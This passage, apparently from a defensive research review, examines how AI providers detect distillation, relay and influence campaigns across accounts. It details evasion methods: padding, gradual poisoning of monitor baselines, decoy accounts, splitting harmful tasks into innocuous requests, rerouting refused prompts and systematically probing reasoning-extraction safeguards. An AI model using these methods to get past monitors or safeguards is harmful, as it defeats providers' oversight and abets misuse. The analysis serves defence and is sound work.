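Companies that test a model before buying it produce the same pattern. When three or ten benign accounts worked through the questions of GSM8K, a public maths test, the original monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation. In the 17 later weeks, the rate was 87% to 88%. Hollowing reduced the rate to 34% for the three-account group, but the ten-account group set off an alarm every week. A test with questions from many subjects caused alarms in only 2% to 7% of weeks. So investigators can use an alarm to decide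 where to look, but it isn't sufficient grounds for suspending anyone.

Such groups are probably more common on a provider's API than in WildChat's consumer chats, because companies send templated prompts, run tests and spread work over several access keys. WildChat's accounts are also approximate, since people in one office may share a network address and one person may use several. Khilar left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which a patient attacker could use to avoid detection. For these reasons, the false-alarm rate on real API traffic is hard to predict.

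### When the campaign is a tiny share of accounts

In these tests, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar tested larger populations to get closer to such low shares, and found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5% or less of the accounts. Some detectors missed the campaign, and others raised too many false alarms.

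The next table shows why. Khilar kept the campaign the same and added benign accounts from other weeks of the year. The thresholds were set with hindsight to give a 1% false-alarm rate, so a provider setting them in advance would do worse.

| Accounts | Share that collude | Campaigns the original monitor caught | Campaigns whose true group scored above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
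| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

At every size, the campaign was still distinctive enough to raise an alarm if the monitor had been given the right 50 accounts, but the monitor's search led to other accounts. Scoring up to 20 groups mostly solved this when Khilar set the threshold with hindsight. With a threshold that a provider could set in practice, the false-alarm rate was 5% at best.

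Splitting the accounts into smaller windows doesn't help. A million accounts would fill 4,000 windows of 250, which at a 2% false-alarm rate means 80 false alarms a week. The colluders would also end up in different windows. Khilar tried one colluder per window, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

### Starting from known accounts

If the search is failing, a few known accounts should help a lot because they narrow it. Khilar tested this with 30% of the campaign known, or 15 of the 50 accounts. The monitor added the 50 accounts whose deviations correlated most strongly with the known accounts' deviations. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts.

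This method does few-shot detection, but it uses an ordinary sentence encoder that was not trained on earlier campaigns. After hollowing, the correlation between two accounts is the cosine similarity of their deviations, so ranking accounts by their average correlation with the known ones is the same as ranking them by how well they match the known accounts' prototype. The results are good evidence that a prototype can work on chat logs, at least for maths prompts that few ordinary users send, and they provide a strong baseline for episodic training.

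A provider would have a harder time than Khilar did. Khilar knew that the campaign had 50 accounts and set the thresholds with hindsight, whereas a provider with five known accounts can't tell whether there are ten more or 500. Khilar also reports only the case where 30% of the campaign's accounts are known, which is 15 accounts, three times as many as this provider has. The benign accounts came from different weeks of the year, so the test left out most of the benign groups that form in any one week.

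The list also includes innocent accounts. The search adds 50 accounts to the 15 known ones, but the campaign has only 50 in total, so at least 15 of the additions are wrong. That many are easy to review by hand, but 15 in 10,000 is a rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 in a million. The true rate could be much lower, since the search had to return 50 accounts whether or not they fitted. The test can't show whether the search would reach the 0.009% that the provider in the earlier example needs.

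The first accounts could come from the monitor when a campaign is large enough to set off an alarm. In the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the original monitor flagged were colluders, but these made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign, or roughly six to 15 of its 50 accounts. For a rarer campaign, investigators would have to find the first accounts another way, such as through a shared payment card.

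### Expanding a campaign by timing alone

A provider that keeps no prompts can still see when requests arrive and when responses finish. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses these times to find the other accounts in a campaign. The method depends on the dispatcher, the part of the attacker's software that selects which account sends the next request.

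Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before it sends another request through a randomly chosen account. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once. When one goes idle, another soon starts, so the accounts take turns. Independent users don't do this. Khilar measures the effect by dividing the variance of the number of busy accounts by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts. For independent users this ratio is 1. For M accounts and programs that are busy a share p of the time, it is

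R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is about 0.2, so the total varies about a fifth as much as it would for independent users.

To find more of a campaign's accounts, the system gives every other account three scores. They measure whether the account tends to be busy when the known accounts are idle, whether its requests start just after the known accounts' answers end, and whether it is busy at the same moments as they are. To choose among the scores, the system hides one known account at a time, tries to find it again with each score, and keeps the score that works best. A provider could choose between few-shot detectors in the same way, without any labels beyond the accounts it already knows.

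The first tests used Khilar's own server, which had 703 accounts, most of them belonging to simulated people. The table gives the AUC for different shares of known accounts. Khilar chose this analysis after seeing the data.

| How the software picks an account | 10% known | 20% known | 30% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random for each request | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Each program goes through the list by itself | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
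| The least busy account | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| One account for each whole task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The campaigns in the first three rows had 40 accounts, so 10% is four. Four known accounts were enough for good results with random choice, but the second and third methods needed eight to 12. When the software kept one account for a whole task, the timing of the known accounts did not help.

Khilar then fixed the method and repeated the test on a server with 742 accounts. With 20% known and 20 minutes of data, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98 for campaigns that chose accounts at random, assigned them by a fixed formula or sent each request through two accounts at once. The AUC was only 0.72 when all programs shared one rotating list, because each account's activity is then linked mainly to its neighbours on the list. The successful methods did about as well when Khilar added simulated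 campaigns to recorded traffic from a commercial AI service, with 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. Khilar also found two groups in the recording, of 46 and 56 real accounts, with almost identical request counts. These groups look like relays that rotate through their accounts.

Timing alone would still leave a large provider with far too many suspects, about 50,000 in a million accounts at an AUC of 0.95. Timing can link accounts, as a shared payment card can, but it doesn't show what they are for. Khilar's tests included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the method found the company's other accounts with an AUC of 1.00.

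## What happens when the campaign adapts to the detector

In most of these tests, the simulated campaigns did not react to the detector. A real operator who keeps losing accounts will probably adapt. Network security researchers have long studied two ways to do this, which are making an attack look normal and slowly changing what the detector classifies as normal. Few-shot detectors have an additional weakness, because one bad example can distort much of what they learn about a campaign.

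### Lessons from intrusion detection

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tested mimicry attacks, which imitate a program's normal behavior, against a detector called pH. pH learns which short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program normally makes, and flags unfamiliar ones. They found that nearly every system call can be used as harmless filler, so an attacker can pad an attack until its sequences look familiar. They modified an existing attack this way, and pH didn't flag it. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly which sequences it treats as normal, because a popular product can't stay secret.

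pH also ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. A provider that keeps only token counts and timestamps has a similar blind spot.

Wagner and Soto warned that a successful detector can stop working once many sites use it, because attackers then learn to evade it. A detection rate measured on today's campaigns may therefore fall once a provider starts acting on the alarms.

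An attacker can also corrupt the data a detector learns from, which is called poisoning. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this on a detector for a large backbone network. The detector summarised a week of ordinary traffic in a few patterns and flagged later traffic that didn't fit them. The attacker added erratic traffic during the learning week, so the detector learned to accept erratic traffic as normal. An average increase of 10% on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. When the extra traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Letting the detector learn more patterns didn't help. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for the same kind of detector in *Antidote*.

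A provider can't avoid the problem by never updating its detector, because ordinary use changes too.

### One wrong example among three

In the earlier worked example, investigators had labeled the accounts at (4,1), (5,1) and (6,1) as misuse, which put the misuse prototype at (5,1). The benign prototype was at (1,2). Suppose they mistakenly label an innocent account at (0,1) as misuse instead of the one at (6,1). The misuse prototype moves to ((4 + 5 + 0)/3, 1) = (3,1).

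An honest account at (2,2) is now at a squared distance of 2 from the misuse prototype, down from 10, and is still at 1 from the benign prototype. Its misuse probability therefore rises from 1/(1 + e⁹), about 0.0001, to 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. For an honest account at (2,1), the probability rises from 0.0009 to 0.73. The mistake also helps part of the campaign avoid detection. The real misuse account at (6,1) is now at a squared distance of 9 from the misuse prototype, so the detector would reject it under the earlier limit of 6.

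Replacing one of k examples moves the prototype by 1/k of the distance between the old example and the new one. Here k is 3 and the distance is 6, so the prototype moves by 2. It would move by 0.3 with 20 examples and by 0.006 with 1,000.

Honest mistakes are probably the main source of such errors. A stolen business account, for instance, contains its owner's prompts as well as the thief's. But attackers can cause them too. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers usually can't edit a training database but can often supply data for it, because researchers collect malware samples from the internet. Similarly, a campaign's operator can't edit the investigators' files but decides what each account sends.

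Khilar, whose monitor looks for groups of accounts that move together, tested a version of this. Five of the campaign's 50 accounts acted as decoys by sending its most distinctive queries. The original monitor still raised an alarm in 92% of weeks, but the group it flagged contained those five accounts and none of the other 45. A provider that used the five as its support set would have correctly labelled examples but a misleading picture of the campaign. The hollowed monitor, which compares only the directions in which accounts deviate from normal use, flagged 49% to 59% of the other 45 accounts, about the same share as without the decoys.

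Image researchers have attacked support sets more directly. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) found that images altered in the usual way to fool a classifier were nearly as effective at poisoning as images designed for the purpose. *FCert* (2024) describes attacks in which the poisoned example has the correct label, so checking labels wouldn't expose it. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) noted that little research existed on poisoned support sets. No published work seems to have tested such attacks on few-shot intrusion detectors or model-access logs, so it is hard to say how serious the problem would be there.

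### Hiding a campaign among ordinary prompts

The simplest way to imitate normal use of a model is padding, which means mixing ordinary prompts into each account. If a detector averages an account's prompts, padding moves the account towards the benign prototype. In the worked example with correct labels, a misuse account at (5,1) moves to about (3,1.5) when half its prompts are ordinary. It is then equally far from both prototypes, and its misuse probability falls from almost 1 to 0.5.

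Khilar measured how padding affects three versions of the monitor. The table shows the share of weekly maths campaigns caught, and includes campaigns that grew gradually, which are discussed below.

| Version of the monitor | Plain campaign, later weeks | Padded, earlier weeks | Padded, later weeks | Grown gradually, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80–86% | 21–24% | 0% | 2% |
| Hollowed | 98–100% | 44–48% | 50–57% | 32% |
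| Hollowed, scoring up to 20 groups | 89–97% | 36–42% | 0% | 0% |

Padding shrinks an account's deviation from normal use but mostly preserves its direction. In the earlier example of a chemistry student and three colluders, if half of each colluder's prompts were padding, their deviations would shrink from (2,0) to about (1,0). Their combined strength in the original monitor would fall from 12 to 3, while the student's would stay at 36. Hollowing scales every deviation to length 1, so the colluders would still have a strength of 2 and the student 0. Real padding weakens detection more, because each account's ordinary prompts also shift its deviation in a direction specific to that account.

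The hollowed monitor caught even more padded campaigns with a second text encoder (89%) and when it was run on whole weekly populations of 260 to 469 accounts (96%). A search that starts from known accounts also compares directions, so it probably shares some of this resistance to padding. But colluders made up more than a tenth of the accounts in all these tests, a far higher share than a large provider would face.

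Liu and colleagues built a detector that compares windows of 1,500 queries with past traffic, and tested it against attackers who chose their queries to look more normal. When hostile queries made up 5% of a window, choosing them this way lowered the detection rate from 84% to between 70% and 78%. When they made up 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The test covered only one task, copying a classifier of film reviews, and they expect that stronger attackers could do better.

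Dilution can also defeat a detector that reads only a user's latest prompts, because enough ordinary prompts will push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues designed their buffer of the most suspicious prompts to prevent this. With the buffer, between 13% and 19% of alarms were correct, whether one in ten or one in 4,000 of a harmful user's prompts was harmful. When the filter judged prompts separately, that share fell from 16% to almost zero.

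Most of that fall is a base-rate effect. The published figures imply that the filter flagged between 54% and 60% of benign prompts at every share of harmful prompts from one in ten to one in 400, so it was no worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones but had more benign prompts to flag. The buffer avoids this by raising at most one alarm per user, though its precision was poor to begin with.

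### Growing slowly enough to seem normal

The hollowed version of Khilar's monitor resists padding fairly well, but all three versions did poorly against slow growth. When a campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the hollowed version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions caught almost nothing.

A long history doesn't dilute this kind of poisoning. The monitor sets its threshold so that 1% of past scores exceed it. With 400 past windows, four scores may lie above the threshold, so if the five highest scores all come from contaminated windows, the fifth-highest becomes the threshold. Eight contaminated weeks would make up less than 1% of the history only if it covered more than 800 weeks, or about 15 years.

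Liu and colleagues tested contamination directly, by adding attack queries to the collection of benign queries that serves as their reference.

| Attack queries in the reference | False alarms | Windows caught, 5% hostile | Windows caught, 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

Detection is close to zero when the hostile share of a window matches that of the reference, because the two look alike, and clean windows begin to look suspicious instead. Operators would notice a detector that flags 63% of honest traffic, whereas in Khilar's test the threshold rises with the campaign and the alarms stop. Contamination of 1% is more worrying for this detector, since it halves detection of the most diluted attacks without raising the false-alarm rate.

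### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who evades the detector but gets little out of the model hasn't achieved much. To measure what each campaign would gain, Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the prompts and answers that the campaign would have collected, and tested it on maths problems. The small model solved 3.5% of them before training. The table shows its improvement after 3,000 queries. The last column covers the later weeks, except for the rewritten problems, which Khilar tested only in the earlier weeks.

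| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the plain campaign's gain | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 10.4 | 100% | All three versions |
| The same, half padded | 7.6 | 73% | The hollowed monitor only |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% | None (earlier weeks) |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 2.2 | 21% | None |

A padded campaign learned about as much as an unpadded one that used half as many queries, so an attacker who can pay for more queries can make up the loss. The campaigns that escaped every detector lost more because they ran short of prompts that were both useful and convincing. A classifier classified only 7.9% of the rewritten problems as the work of real users.

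The 42% figure isn't a dependable upper limit. It comes from one small student model, one maths test and two training runs, and 4.4 points correspond to about 18 of the 400 test problems. The model that rewrote the problems had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a current model would probably imitate users much better. Relays also have an unlimited supply of real users' prompts. Evasion can also leave the student's gain intact. A different student model, which already had some skill at maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900, and padding didn't measurably reduce its gain.

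Other tests provide some evidence that evading detection makes an attack less effective or harder to carry out. In the film-review test of Liu and colleagues, the copied classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the attacker chose less conspicuous queries. Guessing would score about 50%, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the improvement over guessing. Khilar also cites work in which attackers who adapted to SEAT, a detector for image queries, needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Some providers could also mark their answers with a hidden signal that a model trained on them inherits. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found that rewording the answers to weaken such a signal can also make the copy less capable and less like the original.

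All of this concerns distillation, which needs many answers. But someone who wants only 40 answers about industrial software could cheaply hide them among 400 ordinary questions, so the attacker's costs are a weak defence against the campaign in the main example.

Detection also doesn't undo what the attacker has already learned. At 1,640 queries a week, the student model gained 8.8 points in the first week, more than half of the 15.9 points it would gain from 10,000 queries.

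### Protecting the record of normal use

A provider can freeze a copy of its benign reference before a campaign begins, so that later traffic can't contaminate it. In Khilar's earlier test weeks, slow growth cut the original monitor's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and a frozen reference raised it to 44%. But the false-alarm rate was 5.2%, because ordinary use had changed since the reference was frozen. Khilar also tried to detect slow growth by checking whether the gap widened between scores against a frozen reference and scores against a regularly updated one, but this caught only 3% of the campaigns.

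A frozen copy seems useful mainly as a second opinion. Khilar recommends keeping it beside the updated one and checking how the thresholds drift. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from trusted data, controlling what enters the reference, and using estimates less sensitive to a few bad entries. These precautions are sensible, but Khilar lists a defence against this kind of poisoning among the experiments still to be done.

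A few known accounts might help here. Once investigators have found five, they can look up when those accounts became active and set the threshold using traffic from before then. The provider would need to have kept old embeddings or scores, since it usually deletes prompts after 30 days. The provider could instead remove every account near the misuse prototype from the reference. But that would also remove innocent accounts with similar interests, and the resulting threshold would raise too many false alarms on people like them.

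### Adding up evidence over weeks

Padding makes a campaign harder to catch in any one week, but the operator has to avoid detection every week. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching a padded campaign each week, the campaign would have about a 6% chance of going undetected for four weeks.

The chance of a false alarm also grows the longer a monitor runs. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% a week has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks, if the weeks are independent. In Khilar's later data, that chance was about 25%. Khilar therefore also tested the sequential rule described earlier, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%.

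This rule delays detection. With it, the original monitor took three weeks to catch a plain maths campaign and 15 weeks to catch a padded one, by which time the student model had gained 15.5 points. In the later data, the monitor didn't catch the padded campaign within 16 weeks. The hollowed monitor would probably be much faster, but Khilar didn't test it with this rule.

Adding up evidence also can't make up for a poisoned reference, because the monitor compares every week's traffic with that reference.

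### Checking the examples

Careful labelling probably takes less work than any other defence for a few-shot detector. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in five examples is 41%. If a second reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors, that chance falls to about 10%. The second reviewer has only five accounts to read, which is much less work than checking the alarms that a bad prototype would cause.

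Software can help find mislabelled examples by leaving out each example in turn and measuring its squared distance from the average of the others. In the worked example with the mislabelled account, the distances are 2.25 for (4,1), 9 for (5,1) and 20.25 for (0,1), so the mislabelled account, (0,1), stands out. A real member of the campaign that works differently would also stand out, and discarding it would make the detector miss others like it, so a person should decide whether to discard an outlier.

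Another option is to take the median of each coordinate instead of the average, so that the prototype depends less on any single example. Despite the wrong label, the misuse prototype would then be at (4,1) rather than (3,1), and the honest account at (2,2) would have a misuse probability of 0.018 instead of 0.27. With five examples, each coordinate of the median stays within the range of the correctly labeled examples if at most two are mislabeled.

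Some researchers aim for formal guarantees. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that an attacker can change the content or label of at most T support examples, and *FCert* proposes a certified defence against poisoned support sets. With five examples, T can hardly exceed two, because three bad examples would form a majority. Such a guarantee wouldn't help if all five accounts were genuine decoys. The provider would then have to look for more examples another way, such as through payment data instead of prompts.

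### Slowing accounts at random

A provider can also test a suspected group by slowing its accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts become busier at those times or just afterwards. If they do, the accounts probably share work. The test is relevant in practice because a US government advisory cited by Khilar describes campaigns that switch automatically to other means of access.

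In Khilar's simulation, a coin toss decided in each of 12 weeks whether to slow the group. Excluding the two schedules in which every week is the same leaves 4,094 possible schedules. The test compares the observed effect with the effect each schedule would have shown in the same traffic. If at most 1% of the schedules give an effect at least as large as the observed one, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Because the provider sets the schedule by coin toss, neither changing traffic nor a slowly growing campaign can bias the comparison.

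The test raised one false alarm in 120 runs where slowing had no effect on other accounts. When the slowed group contained about half of the colluding accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work elsewhere. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output, which is also useful to the provider.

But the test raised an alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with an honest team whose 20 accounts shared a work queue. The suspected groups also contained innocent accounts, and Khilar estimates that a provider would slow 16 to 42 of them for every campaign it detected. The slowdown would last twelve weeks, which is a long time for a paying customer. The test therefore seems better suited to confirming links between accounts after someone has read their prompts than to finding suspects.

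### When relearning keeps up

Few-shot detection could in principle beat an adaptive campaign by relearning after every change. As a rough model, suppose investigators need g days to confirm each new example, updating the detector takes u days, and the campaign changes every T days. The detector is then up to date for this share of the time:

1 − (k·g + u)/T, or zero if the result is negative.

The next table assumes two days per example and one day for the update. These values are only illustrative.

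| Examples needed (k) | Delay after a change | Up to date if the campaign changes every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 90% | 57% |
| 5 | 11 days | 63% | 0% |
| 20 | 41 days | 0% | 0% |

Finding the examples takes most of the time. If the update took an hour instead of a day, the delay with five examples would still be about ten days. Sangfor's prompt filter takes 16 to 24 hours to update but needs at least 30 examples, so reducing that number would shorten its delay more than faster training would.

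The model is too pessimistic when a change is only partial. If the old detector still catches ten of the campaign's 100 accounts, investigators already have ten candidates to check. Relearning is therefore most likely to keep up with small changes, such as new wording for the same questions, and with campaigns that need many weeks to reach their goal. It falls behind when the whole approach changes at once, or when the campaign reaches its goal before investigators have k examples.

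A campaign's wording may soon change faster than anyone can label it. Roszeitis and colleagues note that network attackers already use generative AI to vary their attacks and tailor them to particular systems. A provider would then do better to look for things that are harder to change, such as payment methods, the software that distributes the work, or the campaign's goal.

Faster updates also make poisoning easier, especially if the detector adds its own alarms to the support set without review. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a detector's stored examples influence every future update, so one corrupted example keeps damaging the detector. Providers that update quickly therefore need a way to undo mistakes. With a prototype, software can remove the bad example and recalculate the average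 in seconds. If the provider has also retrained the encoder on that example, it has to restore an earlier version and repeat the later updates.

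## What AI companies report about campaigns they caught

AI companies' reports on misuse they have stopped are the best public evidence of how real campaigns are discovered. Some investigations began with an outside tip or a single blocked request. In several cases, Anthropic then built new detection from the behaviour of one account. But no company appears to have published how often such detection raises false alarms or how many campaigns it misses.

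### Distillation through fake accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns to train other models on the answers of its model Claude. It attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

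Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic's example of the prompts is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. An honest customer could easily send the same request. It looked suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

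The accounts had more in common than their prompts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, and request metadata linked them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

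In response, Anthropic built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to detect distillation in API traffic, and tools to find coordination among many accounts. The company doesn't explain how these work or how many examples they needed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers much larger campaigns. In one, operators affiliated with Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Their software added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Once an investigator has noticed such a prompt, an ordinary text search can find the other requests that contain it, without a few-shot detector. Anthropic doesn't say whether the prompt exposed the campaign.

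Moonshot had meanwhile begun relaying some of its customers' requests to Claude. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Because the requests came from real users, there is in theory very little in the prompts for a detector to find.

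Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how busy each account was, if the accounts shared the work evenly.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 850 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
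| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 6 |

Six requests a day is ordinary use, so a limit on each account's volume would not have caught Moonshot's relay. Each account in Khilar's simulated campaigns sent 33 requests a week, close to the relay's 39 or so, which makes the simulations realistic in this respect. The relay's 5,380 accounts would be about 0.5% of a million customers. Khilar's original monitor found no campaigns at that share, but thousands of accounts may be easier to find than the 50 in those tests.

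### How the first accounts came to light

The September report also covers nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic credits two of the discoveries to outside tips, two to its "internal detections" and the other five to its own investigations, mostly without saying what started them.

One tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed an operator returning to its platform. That tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing posts about Kenyan politics. The other came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and led to an account that produced pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own systems had apparently not caught either account before the tips.

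In a third case, the first published sign of coordination was on the open web. On 11 September 2025, several supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The sites shared hosting, which helped investigators link about 70 of them to one Claude account. Evidence of this kind is not available to a detector that uses only the access log.

A single blocked prompt can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators followed the connections to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a zero-retention service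 to hide its users' prompts, but its developers also had accounts outside that service. Those accounts probably provided much of the text the investigators could read.

In one fraud case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a detector trained on five such accounts might mostly find legitimate companion apps. Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the operation, but notes that most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which its general checks for account abuse often catch.

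OpenAI's investigations can start small too. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation. The operation was built around a self-described expert community in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good.

Providers can also search for unknown groups of requests without a tip. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries by their embeddings and describes each group to an analyst. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio works without labelled examples, so it could supply the first examples that a few-shot detector needs.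 It would probably work less well for a campaign of five accounts whose questions resemble those of ordinary engineers.

### Harmful work in small pieces

The September report shows that real operators split up forbidden tasks, as the simulated users did in the tests of stateful detectors. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

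An Iranian operator developed malware through 16 free accounts. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the project into ordinary web-development tasks. In another case, a Russian buyer of goods with military uses asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

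These cases are good evidence that judging prompts one at a time isn't enough, but they don't show how well the proposed stateful detectors would have performed. Anthropic found the Yemeni group through an investigation into suspected weapons development, and doesn't say which of the group's sessions first attracted attention.

### Detectors built from one account

In four of the nine influence operations, Anthropic removed a single account and then built new detectors from what it learned about that account's behaviour. This is the closest the companies' reports come to few-shot detection. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the new detectors are hand-written rules, trained classifiers or something else.

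The operator behind the 70 news sites published at least 8,913 articles, so one account can supply many prompts, but it is still only one example for a detector that classifies accounts. If the operator had a second account for a different part of the work, the detector might well miss that account.

Some operators' requests were so regular that a simple rule could have detected them. The Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 posts at a time. A Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts ran a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions in every batch. An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates loaded the same instructions in hundreds of sessions.

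Rules like these are easy to evade, for instance by asking for 47 posts instead of 50. The Kenyan operator also used the same template to advertise shops, so a detector that had learned the format would wrongly flag advertising as well as catching political posts. Anthropic doesn't name any later campaign that the new detectors caught, or say how many honest customers they flagged.

### What operators did after a ban

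Alibaba's operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. The biology platform regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

A ban removes a campaign's accounts, but its operators still have the same goal and often the same software. Few-shot detection from prompts could be especially useful after a ban, because the replacement accounts may do the same work as the banned ones without sharing any of their payment cards or email addresses. Anthropic doesn't say whether Alibaba's operators kept their fixed prompt when they switched account pools, but if they did, a text search would have found the new accounts straight away.

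The developers of the biology platform changed its software so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models, and their software tests failed if such a request reached Claude. If this worked, the most clearly harmful prompts would no longer appear in Anthropic's log, and its investigators would have fewer good examples to learn from.

Campaigns can also change within a day. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to the release rather than to detection, but it moved faster than investigators could have updated a detector. Under the assumptions of the previous section, they would need 11 days to collect five examples and make the update.

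Some operators test the defences systematically. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A Russian espionage group similarly used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite the malware until the products no longer did.

If a company blocks a request immediately, the operator learns which wording failed. The operator learns less from a detector that flags accounts for later review, but can still eventually learn something from a wave of bans.

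Safeguards can also push a campaign to other models. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract cyberattack skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model. Fewer alarms on one model therefore don't necessarily mean the campaign has stopped.

### Metadata, prompts and shared information

Metadata seems to have been the more useful evidence against distillation. Anthropic uses it to recognise accounts that belong to a proxy network, then tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. The company can also require the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity.

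In the influence and surveillance cases, the prompts were often more revealing. Operators working for Iranian state institutions used VPNs to disguise their locations and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their employers, locations and roles in their conversations with Claude. A provider that stored only metadata would have missed these details.

Metadata can also lead investigators to the wrong people. A French-speaking hacker used stolen API keys to attack European political parties for a month, rotating between the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Someone searching by payment card would have found the owners of the stolen keys.

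Correctly linked accounts can also produce bad training examples. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for attack drones, but eight contained only ordinary freelance work. If investigators had given a few-shot detector all nine as examples of weapons development, eight of the nine labels would have been wrong.

Relays cause the opposite problem, because they put many people behind one account. One relay account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The relay's operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Metadata could therefore expose the relay, but finding the grant application among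 the other requests required reading prompts.

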